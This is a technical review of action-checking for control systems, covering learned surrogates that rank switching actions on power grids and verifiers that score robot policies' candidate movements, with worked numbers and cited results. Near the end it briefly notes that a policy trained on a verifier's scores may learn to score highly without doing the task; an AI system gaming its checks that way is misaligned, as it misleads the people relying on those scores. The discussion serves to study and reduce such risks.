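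Simulation-based agents can take much longer on some decisions than on most. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* describes an agent whose networks propose 20 actions for each type of emergency, which it then simulates. Its best version completed 150 of 208 week-long scenarios from the 2023 competition and ran about 70 simulations per step on average. It decided within 0.055 seconds at 95% of steps, but 1% took longer than 1.76 seconds and the slowest took 6.99 seconds. A surrogate does roughly the same amount of work at every decision, so its longest decision time should be closer to its typical one. Dogoulis and Cordy could have shown this advantage by reporting the longest decision times.

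### What goes missing without a final simulation

Dogoulis and Cordy define decision time to include "any optional screening stage", but they don't state whether the test runs had one. The method they describe goes directly from the combined scores to the grid. The decision times don't show whether screening was used, because a simulation of 0.35 milliseconds at one step in twenty would add only 0.018 milliseconds to the mean. It is safest to treat the results as those of an agent without screening.

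They also don't report the surrogate's error, which makes it hard to tell why the agent does worse on 118 substations. They plan to improve the surrogate on the larger grids, so they apparently suspect it is part of the problem. In the example above, suppose action B would really load a line to 1.03 instead of the predicted 0.98. With the correct value, B's probability would be 0.33 and A would rank first. The error of five percentage points makes B rank first, and the agent overloads the line.

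Even a fairly accurate surrogate can mislead an agent that picks the lowest of many predictions, because the lowest predictions tend to have the largest optimistic errors. Suppose every one of the 66,978 actions would load some line to 1.02, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest prediction would then be about 0.93, and all 512 candidates would have predictions below 0.98, so they would look safe to the agent even though none of them is. Real errors are correlated between similar actions, which weakens the effect but does not eliminate it.

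*Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025) warns of a related failure in a search for the grid changes that would force an operator to disconnect the most demand. A purely data-driven surrogate can rank the topologies wrongly, so the paper proposes requiring every candidate to satisfy the power flow constraints as well. The linear solver that Westerbeck and colleagues used has a similar weakness, since most of its candidates on one operator's grid failed the full calculation.

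A surrogate that outputs one number per action also does not show which element is overloaded or how soon it will disconnect. Both mattered in the Czech blackout of 2025. A power flow calculation would at least show the operator where the overload is.

Simulating the chosen action would catch most of these errors and take only about 0.5 milliseconds with lightsim2grid. Even if the agent had to decide at every step, its mean time would rise only from 0.9 to 1.4 milliseconds on 36 substations, still 130 times faster than the oracle, and from 32.4 to 32.9 milliseconds on 118 substations. If the action failed, the agent could simulate the next few candidates before giving up. The surrogate would keep nearly all of its speed advantage, which comes from skipping the other 66,000 simulations.

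### Learned power flow solvers

Some surrogates predict the full state of the grid instead of a single risk, which makes their predictions easy to check. Substituting the predicted voltages into the power flow equations shows how far each node is from balance, without solving them. A single predicted value, such as a loading of 0.98, can't be checked this way.

Physical constraints can also go into the network itself. Dogoulis, Tit and Cordy (2025), in *KCLNet*, predict the flows on all lines and then adjust them so that the power entering each node equals the power leaving it. For a single node, the adjustment is

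$$y' = y - \frac{a^\top y - b}{a^\top a}\,a$$

where y holds the predicted flows, and the vector a and the number b express the balance as aᵀy = b. Suppose 100 MW enters a node and leaves on two lines, for which the network predicts 50 and 40 MW. The adjustment adds 5 MW to each, giving 55 and 45. Correcting one node upsets its neighbours, so KCLNet either repeats the adjustment around the grid until it settles or solves for all nodes together.

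Balanced flows can still be wrong, because the power flow equations also require them to agree with the voltages and the lines' reactances. If the true flows are 70 and 30 MW and the first line has a limit of 60 MW, its true loading is 1.17, but the adjusted prediction gives 0.92. The risk predictor in the Gibbs method reuses an adapted version of KCLNet's encoder, which turns the grid's state into internal features. But it outputs risks instead of flows, so the guarantee of balance does not apply.

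Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, measured how badly learned solvers violate the power flow equations. They trained four networks on a 2,224-bus model of the British grid and computed the power imbalance at each node from the predicted voltages. They also tried two corrections. The one that needs less computation subtracts each network's average error and removes any part of the prediction that doesn't resemble the solved training cases. The other adds one round of the ordinary power flow calculation.

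| Network | Mean imbalance, uncorrected | With the cheap correction | With one solver round as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN-GC | 31.6 MVA | 5.5 MVA | 0.15 MVA |
| GridSFM | 26.9 MVA | 5.1 MVA | 0.12 MVA |
| gridfm-graphkit | 9.3 MVA | 4.6 MVA | 0.07 MVA |
| LUMINA | 129.9 MVA | 6.7 MVA | 0.17 MVA |

Three of the four uncorrected networks did worse than predicting each node's average voltage, which gave a mean imbalance of 12.1 MVA (an MVA is the counterpart of a megawatt when reactive power is included). Even the best network, with a typical voltage error of 0.9%, had a worst imbalance of nearly 2,000 MVA at one node, about the output of two large power stations. The correction, which takes little compute, lowered this to about 500 MVA.

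Small voltage errors can do this because flows depend on differences between neighbouring nodes. If two neighbours' phase angles are both one degree too high, the flow between them hardly changes, but if one is a degree too high and the other a degree too low, the predicted flow can be far off. Kim, Conrad and colleagues found that errors of kinds that don't appear in solved cases disturbed the balance about 1,500 times as much as equally large errors of the usual kinds. When they took lines out of service, most measures stayed stable, but the worst violations, which operators care about most, grew.

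The single solver round improved the results by a factor of 30 to 60 beyond the low-compute correction. A learned solver may therefore be more useful as a starting point for the real calculation than as its replacement. *Test Time Training for AC Power Flow Surrogates* (2025) similarly adjusts the network itself for each new input so that its prediction better meets the physical and operational constraints.

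### Is the learned solver even faster?

The case for learned solvers depends heavily on which solver they are compared with. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (Donnot, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) compares nine physics-based solvers and three learned ones on the same 15 grids. The physics-based solvers differed in speed by a factor of several hundred. On a 118-bus grid, the fastest learned solver computed 65,000 power flows per second, 14 times as many as the popular physics-based solver pandapower on the same machine. But when lightsim2grid, another physics-based solver, could use all the processor cores, it was faster than the learned solver, and so was gpusim2grid, a new solver for graphics processors.

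The physics-based solvers were also much more accurate. Donnot and colleagues found that GENCO, the best learned solver, had a mean imbalance over 1,000 times larger than pandapower's, based on published results for GENCO's most favourable task. GENCO's error was about 80 times larger again when the grid was close to having no valid solution, which is when a safety check matters most.

Donnot also wrote lightsim2grid, and the benchmark used one of its features designed for this kind of task, so the speed ranking deserves some caution. GENCO's developers report up to 30 times the throughput of a conventional solver on large grids, at a looser tolerance. Donnot and colleagues do not dispute this, and they expect learned solvers to be more useful for harder problems such as optimal power flow, which searches for the cheapest safe generator settings.

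Their speed test varied only demand and generation and kept the grid's wiring fixed. In topology control, every candidate changes the wiring, and gpusim2grid cannot yet process different busbar arrangements in one batch. For now, the linear solver in *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* can do this, but less accurately. Hunkemöller and colleagues showed that graphics processors can also run the full calculation for outages.

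RTE and the French research institute IRT SystemX ran a contest in 2024 for learned power flow solvers. Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* that such solvers are needed because assessing the risk of outages over the next 24 hours takes millions of simulations a day. The training data contained at most one disconnected line and combinations of only four substation changes. In a separate test, two nearby lines were disconnected at once. According to IRT SystemX, first prize went to HyPowerFlow, a method for running power flows in parallel on graphics processors. A risk predictor for topology control must handle a much wider range of grid layouts than the contestants' solvers did, since each of its 73,357 actions leads to a different layout.

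### Simulating when the prediction is uncertain

A surrogate can also decide when to call the simulator. Houdouin and Saludjian (2025), in *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators*, use this approach to test an automatic congestion controller that RTE is installing across France. A realistic simulation can take minutes and there may be millions of scenarios, so RTE cannot simulate them all. Their surrogate predicts the highest line loading, as the Gibbs method's does, but it returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The estimated probability of an overload is

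$$P(\text{overload}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They accept the prediction if this probability is below 1% or above 99%, and run the simulator otherwise. In other words, the mean must be at least 2.33 standard deviations away from 1.0.

This rule would accept action A from the earlier example as safe and reject C without simulating either, assuming σ = 0.02 for all three actions. The controller would simulate action B because, at 0.98, it is only one standard deviation below the limit, which gives an estimated 16% probability of an overload.

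The rule fails if the surrogate's prediction is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. RTE's controller limits wind and solar output when a line approaches its limit, so the line's flow rises with production and then levels off. If the first few simulations all fall on the rising part, the surrogate extends the rise in a straight line and predicts overloads that the controller would prevent. Because the estimated uncertainty is low, the rule never calls the simulator again, and the error remains uncorrected. Houdouin and Saludjian fix this by adding extra uncertainty at the start and reducing it as simulations accumulate. The initial amount, 0.1, forces a simulation for every predicted loading between about 0.77 and 1.23.

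They rejected the simpler remedy of simulating some confident cases at random, because most of those simulations would be wasted. That makes sense for offline testing with a slow simulator. But a live controller picks one action out of thousands, and can easily pick one of the few that the surrogate wrongly accepted. With a simulator that returns a result in half a millisecond, the controller has time to check every action it is about to take, however confident the surrogate is.

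Another safe use of a prediction is to decide where an exact method searches first. In *Transferable Graph Learning for Transmission Congestion Management via Busbar Splitting* (2025), a graph network predicts which busbar splits are likely to relieve congestion. An optimisation program can take these splits as its candidates, or use them to choose which switches to settle first in its search. A bad prediction can exclude the best split if the program considers only the predicted candidates, but it only slows the search if the program uses it to set the search order and runs to completion.

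## Robots that check candidate actions before moving

A grid controller can copy the grid's state into a simulator and calculate what a switching action would do, but a robot arm in a kitchen has camera images and no exact model of a cup's weight, the counter's friction or the objects hidden behind a cereal box. It also has to act several times a second, and some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. Even so, checking candidate actions raised the share of completed tasks by 25 percentage points or more in several tests on real robots. These checks offer no guarantee, because most depend on trained models that can also be wrong.

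### Policies, verifiers and world models

The policies here are vision-language-action (VLA) models, networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" and output movements. Developers train them mainly on recordings of people operating robots, so they are imitation policies like those of de Jong and colleagues, but much larger. Many output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the policy predicts ten actions, the robot carries out the first five, and the policy then predicts ten more from new images. Carrying out more of each chunk saves computation, but the robot acts on older images.

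A verifier is a component that scores proposed actions. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 verifiers for robots and explain why they are harder to build than checkers for mathematics or code. A robot has to infer success from imperfect sensors, and each real-world test takes time. The verifier also often has to score actions before the task is finished, because a single wrong action can ruin the task or damage the hardware.

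A world model is a learned predictor of what the robot would see next if it took a given action. It usually predicts a compressed description of the scene instead of a full image:

$$\tilde s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

This makes it similar to the surrogates for power grids, except that no exact simulator is available to use instead when the prediction is doubtful.

*DREAM-Chunk* (2026) uses a world model to predict where each of several action chunks would lead. As the robot moves, it follows the chunk whose predicted state best matches what it observes, so it can switch chunks if something slips. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) compares the predicted futures of several chunks and uses the differences to set how much of a chunk the robot carries out before planning again. Neither method directly judges whether a predicted outcome is good. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and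 colleagues combine a world model with a vision-language model (VLM), which interprets images and text, to make that judgement. They found that ordinary VLMs are poor at interpreting the consequences of low-level robot actions.

### How VERITAS chooses a movement

Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, describe a simpler system called VERITAS. It calculates where each candidate would move the gripper, without a world model to predict what would happen to the objects:

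1. At the start of a task, a VLM receives the first image and the instruction. It identifies the relevant objects, a detector locates them, and the VLM then proposes 5 to 10 waypoints that trace a path for the gripper across the image.
2. At each decision, the policy generates N candidate chunks, usually five. The policy starts from random noise, so the same image can produce different candidates, such as grasping a cup from the left or from the right.
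3. VERITAS projects each candidate's gripper positions onto the image and measures how far they are from the path.
4. The robot carries out the closest candidate, takes new images and repeats steps 2 to 4.

In symbols, if d is the distance between a candidate's motion and the path, the score and the choice are

$$v_i = -d(a_i, \text{path}), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_i v_i$$

Suppose the path passes over the rim of a basket, and three candidate actions deviate from the path by an average of 12, 30 and 55 pixels. The third would hit the rim. VERITAS chooses the first, which is probably sensible. But the first would still score best if it opened the gripper too early and dropped the object, because the score depends only on the gripper's position.

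A score based only on distance from the path would also favour a gripper that sits still on it. Zhang and Shah's more detailed description avoids this by requiring the gripper to reach the waypoints in order, each within a set tolerance.

A more serious weakness is that VERITAS always carries out the best of its candidates, even if all five are bad. The Verify agent for power grids could do nothing instead. Stopping is often safe for a robot arm, so it would be easy to add a minimum score and stop the arm if no candidate reaches it.

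### Success rates and delay

Zhang and Shah tested VERITAS on four simulated tasks, including stacking blocks, and on real robots, using two policies with two tasks each. Checking actions raised the success rate by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on the real robots, without retraining. These figures are apparently percentage points, since Zhang and Shah elsewhere describe a rise from 31.3% to 59.2% as 27.9%. With 50 real trials per task, an average gain of 35 points over four tasks is far too large to be chance.

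They also compared VERITAS with V-GPS, which ranks candidates using a network trained to predict how well things will go after each action. In simulation, VERITAS and two alternative verifiers of their own all beat V-GPS on average. On the real robots, they trained a V-GPS model on data from the same type of robot, and VERITAS beat it on every task. Zhang and Shah conclude that checking an action's consequences explicitly is more reliable than using a learned value. That may be right, but VERITAS's check also drew on a large VLM's general knowledge and a calibrated front camera, so we can't tell from this test why it did better.

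Even a good verifier needs a good policy to propose actions. In the same experiments, PIVOT, which chose among simple predefined movements instead of a trained policy's proposals, never succeeded.

Scoring takes less than a millisecond because the slow VLM runs only at the start of the task. Most of the extra computation goes into generating the candidates, which the policy can do in one batch. With five candidates, the robot still ran at 15 control steps per second. It carried out eight steps of each chunk, so it chose a new one about every half second. In simulation, success stopped improving beyond eight candidates.

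The fixed path saves time but goes out of date if an object moves. Zhang and Shah tried a version that tracks the objects and moves the waypoints with them, but the fixed path worked better in their simulated tasks, where little moves unless the robot moves it. They expect problems in scenes that change quickly.

### Training the policy on checked runs

Generating five candidates adds computation to every decision the robot makes. Zhang and Shah therefore trained the original policy to imitate only the runs in which the checked policy completed its task. The AlphaZero-based grid agent similarly learned from its own search.

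In simulation, the new policy learned from 656 successful runs. Without checking, its average success rate was 9.7 percentage points higher than the original policy's, about three quarters of the gain from checking. Most of this improvement came from block stacking, where the success rate rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The other three tasks must have gained only about 3.6 points on average.

On the real robots, they compared training on 20 to 100 checked runs with training on the same number of human demonstrations, and the results were similar. After training on 50 examples each, the policy trained on checked runs picked up a mouse in 13 of 20 trials (65%) and the one trained on human demonstrations in 12 of 20 (60%). With so few trials, the evaluation could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either kind of data.

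It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to the verifier. Keeping only successful runs is a second filter, and a policy might improve by imitating its own successes from runs without the verifier. Zhang and Shah didn't compare against such a policy. The verifier should at least produce more successes to learn from, especially on hard tasks.

They argue that a policy trained this way will need fewer candidates. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. One could test it directly by running the original and retrained policies with one, two, five and eight candidates and comparing how much checking improves each one. The benefit of checking would probably shrink after retraining, because Zhang and Shah found that checking helped less on tasks the policy already did well. They suspect the policy's candidates are more alike on those tasks.

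### How error falls with more samples

Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, measured how much a policy could gain from proposing more actions. They took 1,000 situations from recorded demonstrations, generated up to 10,000 candidate actions for each, and measured how far the best candidate was from the recorded action. The error e fell with the number of samples k roughly as a power law:

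$$e \approx a\,k^{b}, \qquad b < 0$$

For OpenVLA, a widely used VLA model, 10,000 samples reduced the error by 59.3%. If the law holds from the first sample, b is about −0.1, so each doubling of the samples cuts the error by about 6.5%. Going from one sample to eight would then remove roughly 18% of the error, and going from eight to 64 would remove roughly 18% of what is left.

This result assumes a perfect verifier that always picks the candidate closest to the recorded action. No real robot has one, because the verifier would need the correct action in advance. With this verifier, even choosing from just over 100 completely random actions was better than taking OpenVLA's first choice. The power law therefore shows the potential benefit of a good verifier rather than the performance of an actual one.

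RoboMonkey's verifier is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Kwok and colleagues trained it on 20 million pairs of actions, labeling the action closer to the demonstration as the better one. It reduced the error by 21% with 64 samples, compared with 6% for V-GPS. The power law implies a reduction of about 33% for a perfect verifier.

The success rates also improved:

| Test | OpenVLA alone | With V-GPS | With RoboMonkey |
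|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks | about 38.5% | Worse than alone | 47.5% |
| Four unfamiliar tasks on a real robot | 35% | 30% | 60% |
| Ten long simulated tasks, after fine-tuning | 49.8% | – | 56.5% |

The real-robot test had 40 trials per method, so RoboMonkey succeeded ten more times than OpenVLA alone.

RoboMonkey adds much more delay than VERITAS. It samples five actions from the policy, generates 16 variations around them and scores those, which takes about 650 milliseconds, compared with about 130 milliseconds for OpenVLA to produce a single action on the same hardware. The robot can make only about 1.5 decisions a second, and each one covers a single movement instead of a chunk. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too slow for tasks that need fast control.

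Zhang and Shah compared the two verifiers on small variations of single actions, the kind of candidates RoboMonkey uses. RoboMonkey improved performance on all four simulated tasks, while VERITAS improved it on some and worsened it on others. Zhang and Shah attribute the difference mainly to the test not matching VERITAS's design. A single small movement also provides very little information for a path-based check.

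Neither method can select a good action that the policy never proposes. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) widen the choice of actions by rephrasing the instruction. A VLM prepares several wordings before the robot starts, the policy generates actions for each, and a verifier scores how well the actions fit the instruction. This gave more varied candidates than repeated sampling with one wording. Training a verifier on the data also worked better than training the policy further on it, by 22% on familiar simulated tasks and 13% on unfamiliar ones.

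### Scoring actions without predicting their consequences

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that uses the policy's internal activity as it produces an action to estimate whether the run is heading for failure. The verifier does not use the predicted path or the predicted scene. It is a small recurrent network that takes in the recent history as well as the current step.

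The training data consist of whole runs labelled as successes or failures, without any indication of when things went wrong. Labelling every step of a failed run as bad would be misleading, because the robot may have done everything right until it dropped the carrot. Hide-and-Seek instead compares the highest failure score s in a failed run with the highest in a successful one:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

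With the margin m set to 1, a failed run that peaks at 0.7 and a successful run that peaks at 0.4 give a loss of 0.7. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two peaks. A second term favors scores that stay low before the sharpest rise in a failed run and high after it.

Park and colleagues designed this mainly as an alarm, but they also used it to choose actions. They sampled several action chunks from the π0 policy and executed the one with the lowest failure score. On held-out tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark, success rose from 83.4% to 87.4%, eliminating about a quarter of the failures. They don't give the number of runs, and even with 500 for each method, a four-point gap could be due to chance.

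The network takes about a millisecond per step. A vision-language model used to monitor the same kind of robot run for signs of failure took 2.343 seconds and was less accurate. The average of its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs was 71.2%, compared with 84.3% for the network.

The failure labels seem to be essential. Park and colleagues also tested simple measures of the policy's own uncertainty, which detected OpenVLA's failures about as well as chance. A policy can be confident in an action that is wrong, so its confidence is a poor check on its actions.

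### When the verifier is wrong

Wan and colleagues found that the verdicts that are easiest and quickest to obtain are generally the least informative about whether the robot did the task. Even leading multimodal models make mistakes that are obvious to people, such as judging that a robot opened a drawer when it failed to. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, warn that overconfident judgements from a vision-language model can make a robot perform worse.

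A verifier may also fail in the same situations as the policy, as can happen when a safety check uses the simulator that a grid policy was trained in. *DREAM-Chunk* trains its world model on the same expert demonstrations as the policy, so if those rarely show a cup tipping over, the policy may not avoid it and the world model may not predict it. A verifier that scores actions by how familiar they are to the policy has a similar problem, since a familiar kind of failure can score well.

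As with the surrogates for power grids, considering more candidates can make such errors more harmful. Suppose 1% of a policy's proposals would knock over a glass, and the verifier scores the other 99% correctly but mistakenly ranks the bad ones above them. Without checking, the robot has an 18% chance of knocking over a glass at least once in a task with 20 decisions. With five candidates per decision, it considers 100 proposals and carries out a bad one whenever one appears, so the chance rises to 63%.

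V-GPS had a similar problem in tests by Kwok and colleagues. Its choices got worse when it had more than eight candidates, because a larger set was more likely to contain an action it overrated. The choices made by RoboMonkey's verifier kept improving up to 64 candidates, so the problem depends on the verifier and not only on the number of samples.

Training can find these errors even more effectively, because a policy that learns from whatever a verifier scores highly may learn to get high scores without doing the task. VERITAS is partly protected because it trains only on runs that succeeded.

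Researchers have several ways to reduce these risks:

- **Using few candidates.** VERITAS gains little beyond eight, so a larger set would add risk for almost no benefit.
- **Training on real failures.** *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* fine-tunes a VLM on a policy's own successful and failed runs, because ordinary VLMs miss the small visual differences between them.
- **Using different information.** VERITAS takes its path from a separate VLM, which may catch errors that the policy's training data would not reveal.
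- **Asking for help.** Yuan and colleagues' robot can turn to a person when the verifier is uncertain. This requires calibration, meaning that the verifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Calibration can stop working once the verifier influences what the robot does. A threshold based on past runs gives reliable error rates only if new runs resemble the old ones, and retraining the policy changes them. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the verifier's errors again after training. They also propose scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of verifiers that played no part in it:

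$$\text{share of the gain confirmed} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training verifier}}}$$

If the training verifier's score rises by 0.20 and the panel's by 0.05, only a quarter of the improvement appears in the panel's score. Comparing the two scores is a good way to detect errors specific to one verifier, but it misses errors that the whole panel shares. Completed tasks are better evidence, and the success rates for VERITAS, RoboMonkey and Hide-and-Seek's choice of actions all measure task completion.

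Success rates don't distinguish irreversible mistakes from recoverable ones, because a missed grasp and a broken glass both count as one failure. According to Wan and colleagues, benchmarks that measure safety separately show that policies that complete more tasks are not safer. A robot that handles fragile objects or works near people therefore needs a separate check for damage and collisions, ideally with a backup plan that can stop it in time.
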